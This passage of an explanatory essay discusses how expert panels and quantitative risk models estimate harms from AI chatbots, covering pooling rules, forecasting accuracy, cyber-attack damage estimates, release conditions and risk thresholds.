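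Neither method checks whether the experts are any good at estimating. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method does, by including test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For every question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With 20 test questions, an expert whose ranges are well calibrated should miss about two. If she misses eight, her ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about once in 2,400 sets of 20 questions. Her calibration score is then close to zero. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't do well by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

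Cooke's method gives less weight to experts who are confident but often wrong. Researchers still dispute how much its weights improve on equal weights when the questions are new. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real ones. Engineers can test each other on past equipment failures, but for an epidemic that a chatbot helps to cause, the closest test questions are probably about benchmark scores and laboratory trials, which may require a different kind of judgement.

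### Five experts and a threshold

All three methods give the organisers several estimates, but they need a single one. Suppose five experts put the chance that a chatbot will contribute to a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and its developer has promised stronger safeguards if the chance exceeds 2%. The geometric mean in the table is the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together (or the fourth root, for four experts).

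| Pooling rule | All five experts | Without the expert who said 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.24% | 1.55% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% |
| Geometric mean | 1% | 0.47% |

The developer has to act if the experts' estimates are combined using the mean, but not if the same estimates are combined using either of the other two rules. The result under the mean also depends on one expert, because the mean falls below the threshold without that expert's estimate of 20%.

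If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct chance, and it is also the figure to use when estimating expected harm. The median protects the result from one eccentric or dishonest answer. The geometric mean suits opinions that differ by factors of ten, but it is very sensitive to low answers. A single answer of zero would make it zero, and if the two lowest experts had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would have fallen from 1% to about 0.16%, while the mean would hardly have moved.

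For a threshold meant to prevent a catastrophe, the mean seems the better choice, since overlooking the one expert who is right could have severe consequences. The organisers should choose the rule for combining answers before they see them, and should publish the individual answers too. A single pooled figure hides both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a standing panel on AI progress, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each of these made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts.

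### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Ten points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

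Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table lists four of the risks experts rated most severe.

| Kind of risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
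| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

In these estimates, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm, so financial losses alone could make a risk catastrophic. One expert wrote that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of discrimination by AI under $20 billion a year. If losses are added up across years, that rate would reach $100 billion in five years. A 10% chance of catastrophic harm is therefore not the same as a 10% chance of a million deaths. Saeri's team concedes that the levels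 may not be equivalent across types of harm.

Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into the chance of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for. The categories overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon fits at least two of them), and the same events could cause several of the catastrophes. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

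The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the average, and individual opinions vary far more. About 120 people rated dangerous capabilities, and the width of that interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points. Answers can't fall below zero, so an average of 21.5% with that much spread probably came from many low answers and a few very high ones. The median would then be lower than the mean, as with the five invented experts, and fewer than 18 risks might reach 10% by that measure.

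Recruitment may also have raised the estimates. The team tracked 826 invitations, of which 163 (20%) brought in participants. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to the field, and 79% completed all three rounds. They chose their own areas of expertise and rated severity only in those, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who work on a danger may well have chosen to do so because it worries them. They may also know more about it, and the study can't separate these effects.

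A risk's rank also depends on how the team asked the experts. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by estimated severity.

### From kinds of risk to named chatbots

The study's method would need several changes before it could show whether Claude is more dangerous than Gemini. Some risks, such as competition between developers, come from the whole industry, so the panel would have to drop them or estimate how much one product adds to them. Each question would also have to specify the chatbot's version, its safeguards, how it is released and what it is compared with. For example, how much more likely is an attack that kills over 100 people next year if this version stays on public sale than if customers have to use the next-best chatbot? The answers would probably be small fractions of a percent, which people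 find hard to tell apart. The developer might also replace the model before the panel finished its three monthly rounds.

Drug researchers have already tried a ranking of this kind. David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published *Drug harms in the UK* in the Lancet in 2010. For the paper, a small panel of specialists met for a day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. The most harmful drug on each criterion scored 100, and a drug half as harmful scored 50. The panel then weighted the criteria by comparing how much the gap between no harm and the worst drug's harm mattered on each.

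Alcohol came first with 72 points, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Harm to others accounted for 46 of alcohol's points, and the panel had given the criteria for that kind of harm 54% of the total weight. Heroin and crack both scored higher than alcohol for harm to users. Based on the published part-scores, crack would overtake alcohol if harm to users had about 70% of the weight instead of 46%, with everything else unchanged. Alcohol would therefore stay first if the weights changed moderately, but not if they reflected a view that drug policy is mainly about protecting users.

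Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and a colleague, who were among the critics, objected that a single ranking is a poor basis for drug laws, partly because it blurs the harm a drug does to each user with the harm it does in total. Total harm depends on whether a drug is legal and how common it is, and alcohol is both legal and very common. Nutt replied that a flawed ranking with open criteria was still an improvement on the existing classification. The original paper had acknowledged that legal status and availability affect harm. A similar ranking from a later panel of 40 European experts, which also involved Nutt and Phillips, suggests that the order didn't depend on one group of people.

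Chatbots raise the same problem, since the most popular one could do the most harm in total while being the safest per conversation. A panel could avoid some of the confusion by publishing separate rankings for total harm and harm per conversation. It would still have a harder task than the drug panel, which had decades of data on deaths and hospital admissions and was rating substances that don't change every few months.

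### How good are experts at forecasting AI?

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of those outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the experts had given a 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Four related questions are a small sample, but the forecasters underestimated progress on all of them.

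Later forecasts became outdated just as quickly. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A reader commented that this meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that the previous leaders had solved three between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks, but it still came nearly five years earlier than the median forecast.

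Forecasts of harm are harder to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

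If experts revised their estimate as they said they would, it should now be around 1.5%. But a different panel of 77 people, surveyed after o3's result, again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The second panel had more superforecasters, but superforecasters' answers in the first study were close to the experts'. Perhaps the second panel didn't know about o3's result, or perhaps people are poor at predicting how evidence will change their minds. Either way, a policy based on the first panel's 1.5% would have relied on a judgement the second panel didn't share.

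That second panel predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Parry and colleagues report that its 17 virologists did worst. Their median forecast was that 40% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. With so few virologists, the gap between the groups could be due to chance. But forecasters as a whole underestimated AI on benchmarks and overestimated it in the laboratory, so multiplying a panel's estimates by a fixed factor would not correct them.

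In the tournament, the median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which gave both rules an advantage and may have made the median look more accurate as well.

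The tournament also gives a reason to doubt Cooke's weights for this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In the outbreak survey, too, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk at 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of the group ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and weighting people by their record would have done little to settle that disagreement.

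### One broad question or many narrow ones?

A panel can estimate a chatbot's harm directly, or estimate the steps that lead to it and leave the organisers to combine them in a risk model. SaferAI took the second approach. It asked its panel, for instance, how likely a given type of attacker would be to complete one stage of an attack on a given target with help from a model that can solve hacking problems up to a certain difficulty. In the comments on SaferAI's post, a reader named Fabien and SaferAI's Jakub Krys argued about whether this approach was wise.

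Fabien would show experts the model, tell them what it can do, and ask them to estimate the annual damage. He suspected that the narrow questions, which ask about one stage of one attack, leave out what matters most. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert who estimates total damage can take all this into account.

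Krys answered that experts in SaferAI's workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agreed on them more readily. He also cited a standard textbook that refers to older studies in which detailed questions led to better estimates. Fabien agreed that the studies were interesting but called easier agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The organisers' model then hides that disagreement, because it combines the steps in a way most of the experts might reject.

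According to Krys, expert panels may not be able to estimate harms that have not happened, because the experts may be imagining different scenarios when they estimate the total harm. Narrow questions at least show whether the experts mean the same thing. A model that breaks the harm into steps also shows where the risk comes from, and so which safeguard would reduce it most.

Krys's point about interpretation is serious, since even professional forecasters can misinterpret answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be revised after readers found an error involving a question about how other panellists would answer. An expert who expects 25% of a panel to choose "rapid progress" may think the chance of rapid progress is higher or lower than 25%.

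Correct answers to narrow questions can still produce a wrong total. Suppose an attack has six stages. Half the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other half have a 50% chance. The average chance is 70%, which over six stages gives an overall success rate of about 12%. The true rate is about 27%, because the attackers who reach the later stages are mostly skilled. Experts can avoid this error by estimating each stage only for attackers who have passed the earlier ones, but they have to remember to do so every time.

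Krys conceded much of the rest, including that SaferAI's models treat their inputs as independent and assume that defences don't change. He wasn't sure that the gain from asking narrow questions remains once the answers are combined. Adding the missing connections would mean asking experts for still more numbers. He would like to use both approaches and check one against the other, but SaferAI hasn't had the time or money. That seems the right plan. If the steps imply $10 million of damage and the same experts' direct estimate is $200 million, either the model lacks something important or the experts haven't thought the steps through, and they could discuss the gap to find out which. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a related compromise, in which the experts choose the narrow questions that bear most on a broad one.

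### What the panel knows and who is on it

A large panel looks more reliable than it is if its members have all read the same papers. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 272 experts is only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, it is about as accurate as the average of ten. Sharing information in later rounds can remove mistakes, but it also makes the remaining errors more alike. In the outbreak survey, forecasts moved much closer together after people saw the trial's results and each other's predictions, perhaps because they had learned something or perhaps because they had copied each other. Keeping the first-round answers lets readers see how much of the agreement came from the experts' separate judgement.

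Organisers can reduce shared errors by choosing people with different sources of information, such as a virologist, a police investigator and someone who has tested the chatbot. This is also the best protection against a panel dominated by worried people or by enthusiasts. Inviting a random sample of qualified people would be better than asking for volunteers, although those who accept may still differ from those who decline.

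Conflicts of interest would matter more if a panel rated named chatbots than if it rated kinds of risk. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the 272-expert study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Nine of the panellists worked for leading AI companies, but they could do little for their employers by giving fraud a lower score. On a panel that compared chatbots, they could favour their own company's product and mark down a rival's. Anonymity, which lets panellists speak freely, would also keep readers from noticing this. The organisers could let company staff present evidence and answer questions but not vote.

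Experts with conflicts of interest often know the most, so excluding them can leave a panel less informed. The results of dangerous-capability tests are partly secret, and so is much of what governments know about terrorist groups. Without access to this information, a panel has to guess from public benchmarks. Access can improve its estimates, but the panel may be unable to explain them, since a convincing account of why a chatbot could help with a weapon might itself help someone build one. The panel could still publish the exact question, the version of the chatbot, each member's interests, the rule for combining estimates, and every estimate without names. Outsiders could then check everything except the secret evidence, for which they would have to trust the panel.

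## Can harm ratings be put in a common unit?

Danger levels have no unit, so if OpenAI rates a model High in both biology and cybersecurity, the ratings don't show which danger is greater or by how much. If raters estimated the deaths or dollars of damage a chatbot adds each year, they could compare two models, two kinds of harm, or one model with and without a safeguard.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies should set limits in these terms, as other industries do. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

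Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold. They want companies to keep capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push a model past that limit, and act mainly on tests of those capabilities. Risk estimates could play a more direct part if they become more reliable.

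### The formula

For one kind of attack, the calculation is

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues do this for each kind of attack with AI and without it, and add up the differences. Harm that would have happened anyway therefore doesn't count against the chatbot. Here is an invented example for one kind of attack over a year:

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage |
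|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | $2 million | $20 million |
| With AI | 1,500 | 1.5% | $2 million | $45 million |

The chatbot adds $25 million. Of this, $10 million comes from 500 extra attempts at the old success rate, $10 million from a higher success rate for the original 1,000, and $5 million from applying that higher rate to the extra 500.

Errors in the inputs multiply too. If all three inputs with AI are twice as high as they should be, the true figure is $5.6 million, not $45 million. If all three are half what they should be, it's $360 million. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because independent errors partly cancel out. If each input independently has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, the true figure has a 90% chance of lying between about $14 million and $150 million (assuming bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale).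 But experts who overestimate attackers' skill may well also overestimate how many attackers there are, which would widen the range again.

Errors also build up over the steps of an attack. If an attack has five steps, a 90% chance of passing each one gives an overall success rate of 59%, while an 80% chance gives only 33%. An expert who confuses 80% with 90% at every step therefore changes the estimated damage by a factor of 1.8.

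### Total harm or added harm?

Anterola and colleagues also multiply by a number that depends on how the model is released. Public access through the company's service counts as 1, downloadable weights as 2, and access for vetted users as a small fraction.

Their formula doesn't make clear whether this multiplier applies to all the harm with AI or only to the added harm, but the paper's own tables apply it only to the added harm. It has to work this way, because restricting a chatbot can't stop criminals who never needed it. Suppose vetted access has a multiplier of 0.1 in the invented example. Applied to the $25 million of added harm, the multiplier gives $2.5 million. Applied to the total of $45 million, it would give $4.5 million, which is $15.5 million less than the damage without any AI.

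### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for producing the inputs. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this method as one of the field's few foundations.

Modellers first choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity this gives about 560 combinations, most of them rare or unrealistic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, narrows them to nine with help from four security experts.

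The second step is to break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of passing each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. SaferAI's experts found these narrow questions easier to answer, but each expert may then imagine a different version of the attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

The third step is to estimate all these numbers without AI, mostly from past incidents. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert in one field, and spotting a planted error is probably easier than noticing that a genuine estimate is somewhat too high.

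The fourth step is to choose an indicator of what AI can do, usually a benchmark. It should be relevant to the attack, and the best models should still score well below the maximum. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty. Anyone can then look up a new model's score and find the estimated risk without convening another panel.

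That last advantage can disappear quickly. One of the two benchmarks in the companion paper was Cybench, which Anterola and colleagues rejected seven months later because it had become too easy.

The sixth step combines the inputs by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible damage, which a modeller can use to state, for example, the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion in a year. Murray and colleagues think the method could also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim that it works for slow, diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

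### A first estimate for cyber-attacks

Anterola and colleagues used this kind of model to estimate the effect of releasing a system as capable as Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but victims don't report most cybercrime, and the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence.)

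They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to attacks on whole countries. For each kind, they chose a success rate and a number of extra attempts due to AI.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Range for the $100 billion to $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
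| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Where the multiplier is a range, the right value depends on the attacker. For example, vetting should exclude almost all petty criminals, but a government's hackers could pose as legitimate customers.

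Anyone can change the model's inputs and recalculate, but the estimates are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions. The ranges in the table cover only uncertainty about the baseline, but the multipliers are guesses too. If the multipliers for vetted users were about three times too low, the added harm would pass $1 billion.

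The success rates are just as uncertain. For attacks on large companies, the paper uses 60%, which was Mythos Preview's success rate in the simulated 32-step attack. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the total for public access from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

The total also counts only the damage from extra attempts, and leaves out the damage from existing attackers succeeding more often. In the invented example, it would be $15 million instead of $25 million. If existing attackers also reached the higher success rates that the paper assumes for the six most common kinds of attack, the added harm would be about $164 billion. But the paper also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders at all, which could make the total too high. Common crimes such as phishing account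 for 73% of the total, and defenders may already have good AI tools against those. Even if defence cancelled out that entire 73%, $18.25 billion would remain.

The estimate distinguishes poorly between models. Public access to GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack a third as often, would add $55.9 billion. A model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion, because the phishing estimates don't depend on that test. A rater who saw only these totals might conclude that the three models were about equally dangerous, although only two of them can take over a simulated company network.

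The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar estimate either. A model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate on the simulated attack, with a fixed computing budget, was distinguishable from zero. They would use the lower end of a confidence interval to judge this, so that one lucky run couldn't trigger the safeguards. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after any success, so one success in ten runs would still trigger them.

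### Fifty people or a billion dollars

An estimate of added harm needs a point of comparison. Anterola and colleagues use the definition of catastrophic risk in two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They report that both laws define it as a risk that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Some companies use similar figures. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI's framework addresses attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

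The comparison is imprecise because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the paper's totals are annual. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each add up to $1 billion a year, but no single fraud comes close to meeting the legal definition. A 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion has an expected annual cost of only $100 million, but the attack itself would be ten times the legal threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. The definition also sets a minimum size for a catastrophe but no maximum probability, so a developer still has to decide what probability is acceptable.

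### Where the common unit runs out

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues wanted to measure expected casualties but found too little evidence to estimate them. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern history from which to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many they would kill. No existing test is at once difficult enough for current models, widely accepted and representative of a whole attack.

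They do describe how a calculation would work. An attack has six stages, some of which mainly require information, while others require materials or manual skill. AI has helped most with the stages that mainly require information. Doubling the chance of passing any stage doubles the expected harm, so these gains matter. But if people already pass a stage half the time, their chance can at most double, while if they pass it 1% of the time, their chance could increase a hundredfold.

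Some stages also offer several ways through. If an attacker could try three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, his chance of passing the stage would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A model that included only one route would put it at 20% and badly underestimate the risk.

Once panels have estimated the chances for each stage, the proposed threshold would be met if the simulations showed a large increase at the 90th percentile, such as a doubling of the chance of a successful attack. It would therefore be met even if only a tenth of the simulations showed a doubling, provided that the gains came from the materials and skill stages.

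For automated AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and measured the speed of progress. Their common minimum is five times the earlier trend for three months. They derived it by comparing OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's, which requires double the normal rate for a year. Both the minimum and Anthropic's threshold amount to one extra year of progress, since five times the normal rate adds four extra years of progress per year, or one extra year in three months.

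Anthropic's models gained about 16.4 points a year on an index of general ability between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend, but Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

This test is easy to check, but it can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company might have bought more computers. It also detects acceleration late, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. The paper ends with dollars for cyber, points per year for AI research and no number for biology, so nobody can add the ratings together or use them to say which of the three dangers is greatest.

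### Ways to show uncertainty

Probabilistic risk assessment is the practice of tracing how an accident could happen and estimating the probability of each step. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from one failure to its possible consequences. The American nuclear regulator published the first large study of this kind in 1975. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulator withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the huge failures regulators had worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with minor faults.

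A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which affect which others. Each quantity has a set of probabilities that depend on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, a program updates all the connected probabilities.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new chatbot has the ability assumed in the invented example. If it does, the expected damage is $45 million, and otherwise the damage stays at $20 million. The overall estimate is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 20, or $27.5 million. The developer then runs a test passed by 90% of models with the ability and 20% of those without it. If the chatbot passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%, and the estimate rises to about $36 million. If it fails, the estimate falls to about $21 million.

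Jackson and colleagues favour Bayesian networks for setting cyber thresholds. They find fault trees too static for systems that change quickly, and point out that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs a lot of historical data. Modellers can combine the methods, as SaferAI's team did when it drew its attack scenarios as Bayesian networks and ran Monte Carlo simulations using experts' ranges instead of historical data. A Bayesian network is most useful when inputs rise together, as attempts and success rates do here, or when new test results keep arriving. For a first outline of an attack, an event tree is simpler and easier for outsiders to criticise.

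None of these methods makes up for poor inputs. If 60% of models without the ability could pass the test, instead of 20%, a pass would raise the estimate only to about $30 million. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. They add that a network often reduces a partial success to a yes or a no, and that someone must update its structure as well as its numbers.

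### Is it worth estimating?

An explicit estimate is much easier to audit than a word like "significant". A critic of the invented example can argue that 1,500 attempts should be 1,100 and recalculate. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, its makers know they have to revise it. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

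But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate instead, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented example, lowering the attempts from 1,500 to 1,300 and the success rate from 1.5% to 1.3% reduces the estimated added harm from $25 million to $13.8 million. Outsiders would struggle to disprove either set of numbers, since nobody knows how many attackers there are or how many more people would start because of AI. If AI systems begin to attack without human help, the number of attempts may depend more on computing power than on the number of criminals.

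A figure such as $67.9 billion also looks far more exact than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores" and notes that a risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios. Publishing a range helps only if it covers all the important inputs.

Some harms have no natural unit. If the two parts of the legal definition were equivalent, one death or serious injury would be worth about $20 million, but lawmakers may have meant them only as separate thresholds. It's even harder to put a price on a teenager's dependence on a chatbot or on a manipulated election. Raters could report deaths, financial losses and other harms separately, which would lose the single ranking but avoid hiding a moral judgement in a conversion rate.

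Rare disasters cause a different problem. The worst event in Anterola and colleagues' cyber model costs $10 billion. Adding one more scenario, costing $10 trillion, would raise the annual total by $10 billion if its yearly probability were 1 in 1,000. If the probability were 1 in 100, it would add $100 billion, more than everything else in their estimate for public access. No record of past attacks could show which probability is right. Regulators in other industries often avoid relying on one total by setting separate limits for accidents of different sizes, with lower permitted frequencies for deadlier accidents. AI developers could do the same.

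The estimates are most useful for comparing two ways of releasing the same model. If vetting removes 90% of the added harm, it does so whether that harm is $3 million or $200 million, because an error in the baseline changes the estimates for both options by the same proportion. The developer mainly needs to find out how well the vetting works, which it can test by having people apply for access under false identities.
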